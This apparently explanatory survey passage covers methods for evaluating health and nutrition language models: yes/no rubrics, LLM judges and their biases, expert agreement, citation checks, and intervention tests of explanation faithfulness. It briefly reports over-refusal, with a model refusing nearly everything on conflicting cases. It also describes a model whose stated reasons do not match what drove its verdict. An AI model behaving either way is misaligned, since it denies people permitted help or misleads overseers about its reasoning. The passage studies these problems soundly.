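One way to set a fixed standard is to replace a broad scale with many narrow yes-or-no questions. "How well does the answer use the person's health data, from 1 to 5?" could become "Does it mention the person's blood glucose?" and "Does it take account of their blood pressure?" *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes how Google researchers did this for questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity, and calls the result a Precise Boolean rubric.

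Raters agreed significantly more often with the yes/no questions than with the scales. But the full list was too long for people to complete, so the researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, remove questions irrelevant to the case. It judged relevance correctly 77% of the time, which was enough to keep the gain in agreement. The shortened list took both experts and non-experts about half as long as the rating scales.

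The researchers also tested whether each method could detect worse answers. A model answered health questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions, once with each person's full data and once with key measurements removed and an instruction to ignore personal data. An automatic grader using the yes/no questions consistently scored the second set lower. With rating scales, the difference was smaller and sometimes absent.

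Metwally and McDuff acknowledge that a scale's finer gradations are sometimes useful. Agreement between raters also doesn't prove that the questions are the right ones. Two raters will nearly always agree on whether an answer contains the word "glucose", but the false explanation about slow sugar absorption would pass that test.

### How HealthBench turns criteria into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, assigns points to yes/no criteria. It contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria, written with the help of 262 physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some conversations involve patients and others involve clinicians. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but physicians also agreed on 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many.

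Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should contain, and negative points penalise something it should not. The score is:

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available

In the version that *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes, a negative total counts as 0. In its example, a clinician is treating a patient with haemophilia who keeps bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. An answer earns 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help at once, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. An answer that only mentions fluids gets 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25 points, so its score is 0.

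Here is a short rubric of the same kind for our person with hypertension and diabetes and the low-salt dish that is one quarter sugar. A dietitian would need to check the criteria and points before anyone used them.

| | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advises against the dish, or limits it to a very small portion | +8 |
| 2 | Gives the high sugar content as a reason and connects it with diabetes | +7 |
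| 3 | States that the low sodium content suits the person's blood pressure | +3 |
| 4 | Suggests a suitable alternative | +2 |
| 5 | Approves the dish without any limit | −10 |
| 6 | Claims that low sodium makes the sugar harmless | −8 |

The positive points add up to 20. Four answers show how the scoring works:

| Answer | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "No. It is low in salt, which helps your blood pressure, but a quarter of it is sugar, which is too much for someone with diabetes." | 1, 2, 3 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
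| (b) "That much sweetness would push up your blood glucose, and with diabetes you should have a spoonful at most." | 1, 2 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| (c) "Yes, it has only 100 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, so it is fine for your blood pressure." | 3, 5 | −7/20, counted as 0 |
| (d) "Yes. Because the dish is low in sodium, your body absorbs its sugar slowly, so it will not disturb your glucose." | 5, 6 | −18/20, counted as 0 |

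Answer (b) scores well although it shares almost no words with (a). The verdict now decides most of the score, whereas ROUGE treated it as one word in twelve. Counting negative results as 0 loses information, because (c) and (d) get the same score although only (d) contains an invented mechanism. The point values are also a matter of judgement. If criterion 5 deducted only 2 points, (c) would score 0.05 instead of 0, and a system that often gave such answers would score slightly higher than one that never answered.

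### Errors that no criterion covers

If answer (a) ended with "You can skip your diabetes tablets on days when you avoid sugar," it would still score 0.90, because no criterion covers tablets.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss medical errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to questions from HealthBench and two newer benchmarks, and had another model insert one medical error into each answer while leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they concluded that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubrics often gave both answers the same score, in one example even though the altered answer gave a dose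 a hundred times too high.

Criteria that required checking a particular fact worked best. In a separate test with 490 pairs of true and false answers, Farrow and colleagues measured how often the true answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. For the false answers that were hardest to detect, detailed criteria achieved 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Without the fact-checking criteria, the figure fell to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 4% to 39%.

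Adding criteria for known types of error helped, but somebody has to anticipate those errors. Checking the answer's claims against retrieved documents caught some errors that the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers. For nutrition, a sensible minimum would be a few standing criteria in every rubric, such as "gives no advice to change or stop a medicine" and "recommends nothing that conflicts with the person's medicines or allergies".

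Newer benchmarks change other parts of HealthBench's method. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI published in 2026, has 525 cases in which a model must reply to a clinician. At least three physicians reviewed each case, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians. The benchmark adjusts its scores for length because, as *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, response length can influence automatic grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) has 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, and an answer that meets too few of them gets no credit. PhysicianBench, which tests work with electronic patient records, is stricter still, because a case counts as a success only if the model passes every check. That rule suits safety criteria better than adding up points, because good advice about fibre does not make up for a dangerous interaction with warfarin.

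### How an LLM judge works

Few projects can pay physicians to apply thousands of criteria, so a language model usually applies them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 made all 41,180 decisions, each in its own request.

The prompt contains the question, the answer and the criterion, and sometimes a reference answer or the patient's record. For our dish it might read: "Decide whether the answer gives the high sugar content as a reason and connects it with diabetes. Reply 'met' or 'not met' and quote the words that support your decision." A program then adds up the points. Other judges instead score the answer on a scale from 1 to 5, as in IndoNutriQA.

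GPT-4.1 applies the consensus criteria about as consistently as physicians do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranges from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between a physician and the model. The model's macro F1, the average of its F1 for "met" and its F1 for "not met", is 0.71. Averaging the two prevents a grader from doing well by always choosing the more common label. About 77% of the physicians' labels were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro F1 of only 0.44.

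The same criteria can produce quite different results with a different judge. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, apply general criteria to pairs of HealthBench answers. It gave the better answer a higher score only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. GPT-5.5 picked the better answer 64% of the time without any rubric. Dhole and colleagues also had language models turn the criteria into ordinary computer programs, which ran up to 192 times faster but picked the better health answer at most 53% of the time. Programs may be more useful for narrow checks, such as whether a stated sodium content matches the food database.

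LLM judges also have several known biases:

- **Length.** A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. In the study of Google's summaries, 70% of the criteria described content to include and only 30% content to avoid.
- **Order.** A judge that compares two answers may favour the one it reads first, so researchers often run each comparison in both orders.
- **Self-preference.** A judge may favour answers from its own model family. The problem can also arise when one model both writes the criteria and applies them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of rubrics, cites an experiment in which this inflated the scores, while criteria written by people did not. The review also reports that judges became about 27% more accurate when experts' criteria replaced those written by models.
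- **Leniency.** A judge may give nearly every answer a high grade, which leaves little to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Fatyanosa and colleagues tested for self-preference in IndoNutriQA, where GPT-4o-mini graded answers by OpenAI models, including its own. Because OpenAI's models might really give better answers, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a control. GPT-4o-mini graded OpenAI's systems 0.31 points higher than Claude did, and the other systems 0.19 points higher. The difference of about 0.12 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but with only four OpenAI systems, the test could have missed a moderate bias.

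### Three experts and a judge in IndoNutriQA

IndoNutriQA provides the most direct test of an LLM judge in nutrition. Fatyanosa and colleagues selected 50 answers of widely varying quality from 20 systems. A registered dietitian and two nutritionists independently rated each answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, completeness and clinical safety, without knowing which system had written it or how the LLM judges had graded it.

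The agreement figures below are quadratic-weighted kappas, which weight large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. For example, a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

| Agreement between | Factuality | Completeness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the experts | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini and the experts' average | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
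| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Both judges come fairly close to the experts on factuality and completeness, but the comparison is not quite like for like. An average of three experts is steadier than any one of them, so it is easier for a judge to match. On the other hand, the 0.78 comes from a single pair of experts. Across all three, a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.59 for factuality, so the third expert evidently saw some answers differently. GPT-4o-mini's agreement on factuality also varied with the type of question, at 0.92 for dietary recommendations but 0.48 for short factual questions.

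GPT-4o-mini gave the answers an average safety score of 4.92 out of 5, while the experts gave them 3.78. Because GPT-4o-mini gave nearly every answer top marks, its scores can't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Claude was less lenient, but its average was still 0.58 points above the experts'.

The experts also left 53 optional comments on 37 of the answers. The most common complaint was that something was missing (18 answers). In six answers, the nutrition diagnosis broke the professional format, usually because the model expanded the "S" in "PES" as the Indonesian word for "solution" instead of "signs and symptoms". The judge's list of error types had no category for this error.

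In five answers (10%), the experts found unsupported content that the judge had not labelled as hallucination. Three contained figures that nobody could check against the reference. The other two were more serious because the model described a weight-loss trend in a patient whose record contained no weight history. GPT-4o-mini rated these answers 4 for factuality and 5 for safety.

Part of the problem is that the experts had the patient's diagnosis and body measurements, while the judge had only the reference and the answer. Neither of these showed that the patient's record contained no earlier weights. Developers can fix this part by giving the judge the record.

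The rating scale was also at fault. The experts gave the five answers with unsupported content an average of 4.2 for factuality and 4.0 for safety. They identified the problem in their comments, but it barely lowered their scores. Even a judge that reproduced the experts' scores perfectly would therefore have rated these answers highly. A yes/no question such as "Does the answer state anything about the patient that is not in the record?" would have revealed the unsupported content.

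The same experts formally flagged three of the 50 references and criticised two more in their comments, which is the basis for the estimate that 6% to 10% are doubtful. In one reference, the percentages of protein, fat and carbohydrate in a diet did not add up to 100%. Two of the three experts had helped to write the references, so a fully independent panel might have found more errors.

### When the experts disagree

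Checking an LLM judge's safety scores against experts has no clear meaning in IndoNutriQA, because the experts didn't agree with each other on safety. GPT-4o-mini's kappa of 0.13 might reflect a poor judge, expert ratings that no judge could match, or both. Claude's higher kappa of 0.48 measures agreement with an average of three conflicting opinions, which may not match what any of the three experts believed. Fatyanosa and colleagues therefore treat all their safety scores as unvalidated.

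HealthBench has a milder version of the problem. In 22.5% of cases, physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed almost 61,000 of the physicians' decisions to find out why. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, which suggests that little of the disagreement arose because some physicians were stricter than others. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Medical specialty made little difference. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between.

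Missing information did matter: the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty, where the evidence itself is unclear, had no measurable effect. In our example, one dietitian might picture a spoonful of the sugary dish and another a full bowl, so they would disagree about the advice even though they agree entirely about diabetes. Stating the portion would easily settle the matter. However, missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

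Narrower criteria are another remedy. To judge whether an answer is safe, raters must weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and their own tolerance for risk, but a dietitian can look up whether it recommends a food that conflicts with the person's medicines. The Google study supports this approach. A comparison of the other two studies also suggests that it helps, though they differ in many other ways. Raters' strictness explained little of the variation with HealthBench's yes/no criteria, but on IndoNutriQA's 5-point safety scale the experts' averages were as much as 1.72 points apart. Narrow criteria still leave some judgements to be made, such as whether a small portion of a sugary dish is acceptable for a particular person.

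Experts can also discuss the cases they disagree on and settle on one answer, which is called adjudication. HealthBench Professional's physicians reviewed each case in three phases. Adjudication catches slips and misread records, and it provides a single label for testing a judge. However, it can make an open question look settled, especially if one panel member is more senior or more persistent. Keeping the original votes alongside the final label avoids this.

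A benchmark can record each expert's vote, for example that two of three dietitians would allow the dish in a small portion and one would not. Researchers can then test whether an LLM judge is less certain about such cases than about unanimous ones. They can also report the judge's agreement with each expert separately, which would show whether it matches the strictest or the most lenient.

A developer deciding what to release has to settle whether an answer is safe, and may choose to treat it as unsafe if any expert gives a specific reason for concern. This reduces the risk that averaging the experts' ratings hides a real danger. But a system tuned to that standard might learn to refuse almost everything, as GPT-4o-mini did on NGQA's conflicting cases. The rubric therefore also needs to deduct points for refusing foods that the person could safely eat.

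## Is each claim supported by the evidence?

An attribution check splits an explanation into claims and compares each one with the evidence, so it can catch statements such as the invented weight-loss trend in IndoNutriQA. Because the check measures source faithfulness, its result depends on which evidence the checker receives.

### The check step by step

Suppose our person with hypertension and diabetes asks about the dish that is low in sodium and one quarter sugar. The model has the person's record, a diabetes guideline and the dish's entry in a food database. It replies: "No. The dish has only 100 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams, but it has 35 grams of sugar. Your blood glucose has been rising for months, and the guideline limits people with diabetes to 10 grams of sugar per meal." It cites the database for the two nutrient values and the guideline for the sugar limit, but cites nothing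 for the claim about blood glucose.

The checker, which is usually a language model, first splits the explanation into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. "It has 35 grams of sugar" becomes "The dish contains 35 grams of sugar per 100 grams." The checker then finds the passage or data field that each claim depends on. This is easier if the model cites single sentences, as in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, where the answers cite individual sentences of a hospital note. Finally, the checker labels each claim:

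| Claim | Cited source | What the evidence contains | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dish contains 100 mg of sodium per 100 g | Food database | 100 mg | Supported |
| The dish contains 35 g of sugar per 100 g | Food database | 25 g | Contradicted |
| The person's blood glucose has been rising for months | None | A diagnosis of diabetes, but no glucose readings | Not addressed |
| The guideline limits people with diabetes to 10 g of sugar per meal | Guideline | Advice to limit added sugar, without a figure | Not addressed |

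The supported share is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, which is 1/4 here. It counts every error equally, although some matter more than others. The wrong sugar value doesn't change the verdict, because 25 grams is still above NGQA's threshold for "high sugar", but the invented rise in blood glucose could frighten the person or lead them to change their medicine.

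Two more scores apply when a model cites its sources. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) define citation recall as the share of statements whose cited passages together fully support them. A statement without a citation counts as a failure even if it is true. In our example, citation recall is 1/4.

Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a statement its citations fully support. A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement on its own and the remaining citations still do. The reply has three citations and only the first meets both conditions, so precision is 1/3. If the reply also cited a general article about salt for the sodium value, precision would drop to 1/4 and recall would stay the same.

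Under this definition, a source that supports only part of a sentence can count as irrelevant. For example, a sentence might give a food's sodium and sugar content and cite two sources, a label that lists only sodium and a database entry that lists both. The label would count as irrelevant, although it confirms the sodium content.

### How often citations support the claims

SourceCheckup, a 2025 system, applies this kind of check to medical answers, using an LLM to judge whether the web pages a model cites support its statements. According to *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), at least half of the responses it checked were not fully supported. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that working links did not ensure full support, even when the model had retrieved sources before answering.

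The share of responses that are fully supported is usually lower than the share of claims that are supported, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a response. If 90% of claims are supported and errors are independent, a response with seven claims has a 48% chance of being fully supported (0.9⁷). Most claims can therefore be supported even when half of the responses are not fully supported.

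*Verifiable by Construction* tests whether a reader could verify an answer without opening the source. Fourteen models answered 222 questions about four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. A program checked that each quote was in the guideline, and an LLM judge, which saw only the question, the claim and its quotes, decided how much of the claim they supported. The table shows percentages of all claims for three of the models:

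| Model | Has a genuine quote | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 scores 98% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. For example, the quote "limit foods with added sugar" only partly supports "People with diabetes should limit foods with added sugar," because it doesn't show whom the advice is for. The last column suggests that, for most of the claims without full support, the model had read guideline sections that fully supported them but quoted too little. The 37% figure is relevant to readers who want to verify the answer quickly, while 85% better indicates whether the model invented things.

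Citations added after an answer is written are much less reliable. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer factual questions from memory, then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each statement. The answers were almost as correct as those ChatGPT wrote when given passages (38.3 against 40.4 on their measure), but citation recall was 26.7% instead of 73.6%. These are 2023 models, but the result shows that an answer can be right even when its citations don't support most of its statements.

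### How well automatic checkers agree with people

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely copied version of the supported share, which it calls faithfulness. With one prompt, a language model turns each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. With a second, it judges whether the retrieved text supports each statement, and must give a short explanation before each "yes" or "no". The score is the share of statements that get a "yes", so it doesn't distinguish claims the text contradicts from claims the text doesn't address.

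To test the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 50 questions about recent events twice, once with the relevant Wikipedia text and once without it. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer that human annotators considered more faithful 95% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with the annotators 72% of the time when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and 54% when it simply chose between the two. Splitting answers into statements clearly helped. But the test was easy because one answer in each pair was written without the text, so it doesn't show that RAGAS would detect an error such as 35 grams where the source has 25.

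TBFact adds a check for missing information. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, developed it for tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists discuss a patient's treatment. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits both the AI-written summary and a reference summary into claims.
2. It rates each claim's importance as high, medium or low.
3. It checks each summary's claims against the other summary and gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none.
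4. It classifies the failures as omissions or unsupported claims.

In TBFact, precision is the average score of the AI summary's claims, and recall is the average score of the reference's claims. Blondeel and colleagues left out reference facts that the available records couldn't confirm, because physicians' references can contain facts the model could not know. TBFact's F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with expert assessments of summaries for 71 patients.

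In a much larger study, TBFact agreed less well with oncologists. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, compared several metrics with overall ratings from 1 to 5. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Text and origin of the cases | ROUGE | TBFact F1 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, US molecular tumour boards | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
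| Summaries, regional US cancer centre | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Summaries, Stanford | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Summaries, Essen | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Recommendations, regional US cancer centre | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Recommendations, Essen | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Recommendations, University of Washington | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

TBFact outperforms ROUGE on all three sets of recommendations, but not consistently on summaries. The very low figures for summaries from the regional centre mean little, because 91% of the overall ratings there were 4 or 5, leaving little variation to predict.

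The drop from 0.73 probably reflects a difference in what the experts judged. Blondeel and colleagues' annotators assessed individual claims, as the metric does, while these oncologists rated a text as a whole. In the molecular tumour board cases, oncologists also graded the summaries fact by fact, and TBFact's recall correlated at 0.76 with the share of reference facts they found, but at only 0.29 with their overall ratings. In the Stanford cases, however, even the correlation with fact-by-fact grading was only 0.27. TBFact can therefore count facts well in some settings, but the quality of a summary depends on more than that count.

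*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical checker that tries to correct errors as well as find them. It splits answers into a median of seven claims and retrieves new guideline passages for each one. A language model then judges each claim true or false, rewrites the false ones up to three times and revises the answer.

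On 60 test questions about prostate and breast cancer, every fact that the system flagged was wrong, but it found only 47% of the wrong facts. On 40 real tumour-board cases, it found 46%, and 85% of its flags were correct. Its corrections improved half of the tumour-board answers and worsened 7.5%. The whole process used about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone.

Such a checker is more useful for finding errors than for certifying that there are none, since it missed about half of the wrong facts. When Vladika and colleagues made it stricter by adding four worked examples to the prompts, it caught 78% of the wrong facts, up from 44%, but only 61% of its flags were correct, down from 95%.

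### Checking numbers against a food database

Nutrition claims are often easier to check than claims in most of medicine, because many concern numbers listed in a database. A program can check these without using a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It extracts the food, nutrient, amount, unit and portion from each claim, finds the food's entry, converts the amounts to the same basis and compares them.

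For our dish, "A 300-gram serving contains 75 grams of sugar" is correct because the dish contains 25 grams of sugar per 100 grams. "It contains 0.25 grams of salt per 100 grams" is also correct. The database lists 100 milligrams of sodium, and salt weighs about two and a half times as much as the sodium in it. A language model that compares only the wording could easily misjudge either claim.

Nutrition tags allow the same kind of check on claims without numbers. For example, the claim that our dish is low in sodium is true under NGQA's threshold. The program needs to check tags separately from amounts. If it allows a 5% rounding error, it will accept "22 grams of sugar" for a food with 23 grams, even though only 23 grams is above the 22.5-gram threshold for "high sugar".

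The comparison is exact, but interpreting the claim and finding the matching database entry are not. "Lasagne" may match several entries with different amounts of salt, and "25 grams of sugar" may mean per 100 grams or per serving. The program should report such claims as ambiguous instead of choosing the entry or portion that agrees with them. A benchmark may also define "low sodium" differently from a dietitian or food label.

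Claims based on calculations can also be checked. *An LLM-RAG Approach for Healthy Eating Index-Informed Personalized Food Recommendations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Healthy Eating Index, which measures how closely a person's diet follows US dietary guidelines. The system calculates a person's score with and without a change, such as adding a fruit, and gives the language model the difference. If the model writes that the fruit would raise the score by three points, a program can repeat the calculation to check the claim. It cannot confirm that the fruit suits this person, because the index measures the general quality of a diet.

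### Claims that lose their meaning when split

The share of supported claims depends on how the checker divides the text into claims. In our example it is 1/4. If the checker splits the sodium claim into "The dish contains sodium" and "The amount is 100 milligrams per 100 grams," the share rises to 2/5. If it keeps both nutrient values in one claim, the share falls to 0/3. Comparisons between systems are therefore fair only if the same checker splits every answer the same way.

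Splitting an explanation into claims can also remove context. "You can have a spoonful if you eat it with a meal" is different advice from "You can have a spoonful." *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024), a study of travel texts, found that GPT-4 gave the lowest faithfulness grade to 6.8% of correct sentences when it saw them one at a time, mainly because single sentences gave incomplete information.

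The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. Farrow and colleagues' prompt for this also requires the exact words the claim came from, so that a person can check the rewrite. But rewriting can lose information. In the prompt's own example, an instruction to keep "this 80-year-old" from eating or drinking until a stroke risk is cleared becomes one about "a patient with suspected TIA" (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply), which omits the patient's age. In dietary advice, the omitted detail could be kidney disease.

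The same prompt separates claims about medicine from claims about the patient, and the checker looks up only the medical claims. In our example, it would not check the invented rise in blood glucose. Vladika and colleagues instead let the checker use the patient's details in the question as evidence. A dietary checker should likewise use the person's full record as evidence.

The main claim of an explanation is often that one fact is the reason for another, and this claim can be lost when the explanation is split into separate statements. For example, "The dish is unsuitable because it contains 100 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams" might be split into "The dish is unsuitable" and "The dish contains 100 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams." Both statements are true of our dish, but the sodium is not why it is unsuitable. The checker should therefore keep the causal link as a separate claim.

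### Pages on the right subject

A cited page can be about sugar and diabetes without supporting the claim it is cited for. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured relevance and support separately for 14 models on general research questions. Every link that GPT-5.4 gave worked, and 94% of its citations led to a page on the right subject, but only 48% led to one that supported the claim. The support rates of the other leading models ranged from 39% to 77%.

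Cited claims were less well supported when the model could search more. When GPT-5.4 was limited to two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of its cited claims passed the check, but only 17% passed when the limit was 150. Relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Some of the failures may come from how Onweller and colleagues assigned citations. Their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have belonged to only some of them. *Verifiable by Construction* applied each citation only to the nearest claim.

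A checker that relies on similarity would miss the difference between relevance and support. Developers can test for this with pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as 25 and 35 grams of sugar for the same dish. A checker that accepts both is probably matching the topic and not checking the figure. Making the checker quote the words that support the claim also helps, since a reader can then see whether the figure is there. Embeddings are still useful for finding candidate passages, but they shouldn't be used to decide the label.

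### True claims that the sources don't contain

"Eating a lot of sugar raises blood glucose in people with diabetes" is true, but neither a food database nor a patient record contains it. A strict check therefore labels it "not addressed", the same label it gives an invented claim. As a result, a model that explains its advice well could score lower than one that only lists nutrient values.

The best solution is to include a guideline or textbook that covers such general knowledge. The checker could instead rely on its own knowledge, but that may contain the same errors as the model's. The checker's prompt in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) forbids outside medical knowledge for medical claims. Claims that still have no source need a separate check, because removing them all would make explanations less useful.

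### Sources that are wrong

An attribution check does not test whether the sources are correct, so an error in a patient's record can make a false claim look well supported. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, added an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, to hospital notes and had language models summarise them. With the main model they tested, the diagnosis passed into the summary in 25% of cases when it often occurs with the patient's main condition, and in 16% when it rarely does. Standard quality metrics showed no detectable change.

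A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of these appeared in a summary, and the clinician considered five of them likely to cause unnecessary tests or changes in treatment. A checker that compared the summary with the altered notes would find support for all seven. Similarly, if a patient's record wrongly listed kidney disease and a model advised against bananas because of their potassium, a checker could find support for that advice in the record.

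Developers can reduce this risk by checking the sources as well as the claims. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) records whether the source that supports each statement is credible. For health advice, *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the type of study, its date, the people it covered and the institution behind it. For a food database, the date matters most, because manufacturers change their recipes.

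Several sources may also share one origin. For example, three articles about a single trial of a low-sugar diet do not independently confirm its findings. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* reports that LLM-based checkers give too much credit to repeated evidence from the same trial.

### Omissions and bad advice

If a reply approves our dish only for its low sodium, every reason it gives can be fully supported even though it ignores the sugar and the diabetes. A model could even raise its share of supported claims by stating fewer facts. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which copying the first sentences of a retrieved passage and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores, even though the text often fails to answer the question.

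Finding omissions requires a list of what the explanation should contain. TBFact takes this list from a reference summary, and Blondeel and colleagues treat recall as their main result because leaving out important facts is riskier than adding unnecessary ones. When they told the model which kinds of facts mattered, its recall of highly important facts rose from 0.66 to 0.84. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* argues that evaluation should consider whether an answer accounts for the relevant details of the patient's case. For dietary advice, the list could come from the person's conditions, medicines and allergies, together with every nutrient in the food that affects them.

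Even a complete set of true facts doesn't guarantee a sound verdict. Yim and colleagues provide the clearest evidence, from a version of TBFact that needs no reference and checks claims against the patient's full history. They applied it to treatment recommendations for skin cancer patients in Essen and compared it with an oncologist's overall ratings:

| Model | Supported by the patient's history (0 to 1) | Oncologist's rating (1 to 5) |
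|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.61 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3 | 0.49 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.41 | 3.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.37 | 3.39 |

MedGemma's recommendations had the most support in the patient's history but the lowest rating. Across 250 individual recommendations, support and rating were almost uncorrelated (Spearman correlation 0.03). Yim and colleagues explain that a long history offers some support for most statements, including unimportant ones. More fundamentally, a history can show that a patient had surgery in March, but not which treatment should come next.

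Likewise, a food database can confirm our dish's sugar content and a medical record can confirm the person's diabetes, but neither can confirm the verdict. Yim and colleagues suggest using the reference-free check as a cheaper filter before an LLM judge. A nutrition assistant could similarly hold back any reply with a contradicted claim or an unsupported claim about the patient, then have the verdicts in the remaining replies graded by a dietitian or against a rubric.

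## Does the explanation report what led the model to its answer?

A dietitian may agree with a model's verdict, and every reason the model gives may match a food database, even though the model reached the verdict in some other way. Suppose a woman with hypertension asks two models whether she should eat a miso soup. Both receive her profile and the soup's database entry, which lists 400 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams. Both reply, "No. The soup is high in sodium, which is bad for your blood pressure." Model A used the sodium value and her diagnosis, while Model B ignored both and guessed from the name, because miso soup is usually salty.

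The two replies are identical, so comparing them with a reference text cannot distinguish them. Neither can a dietitian or an attribution check that examines only the reply. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), rubrics have the same limit because they check what a model states, not why. Finding out how a model decided requires an intervention, which means changing something the model reads or writes and seeing whether the verdict changes.

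### Changing one fact at a time

The simplest interventions change a fact that the explanation cites, or one that it omits, and leave everything else alone.

| Version of the question | Model A | Model B | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | Nothing about how either model decided |
| Sodium changed to 60 mg (cited) | Yes | No | A relied on the sodium value, and B did not |
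| Hypertension removed from the profile (cited) | Yes | No | A relied on the diagnosis, and B would refuse the soup to anyone |
| Name changed to "vegetable soup" (omitted) | No | Yes | B relied on the name, which its explanation leaves out |
| Age changed to 57 (omitted) | No | No | Neither relied on her age, so both were right to leave it out |

Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so an experimenter has to ask each version of the question many times and compare the shares of "yes" and "no" answers.

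Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this comparison into a score. They measure a fact's causal effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after the change. If p is the share of each answer before the change and q the share after it, then:

effect = sum over all answers of q × ln(q/p)

If a model says "no" 90% of the time before the change and 50% after it, the effect is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the shares stay the same, the effect is 0. Matton and colleagues then measure how often the model's explanations present the fact as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question is the Pearson correlation between these two measures across all the facts in the question.

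This example considers sodium, hypertension and the soup's name. It assumes that all edits that change the verdict have the same effect and that the others have none. Model A scores 1 because its explanation mentions every fact that affects its verdict and no others. Model B scores −1 because its explanation leaves out all of those facts and mentions all the rest.

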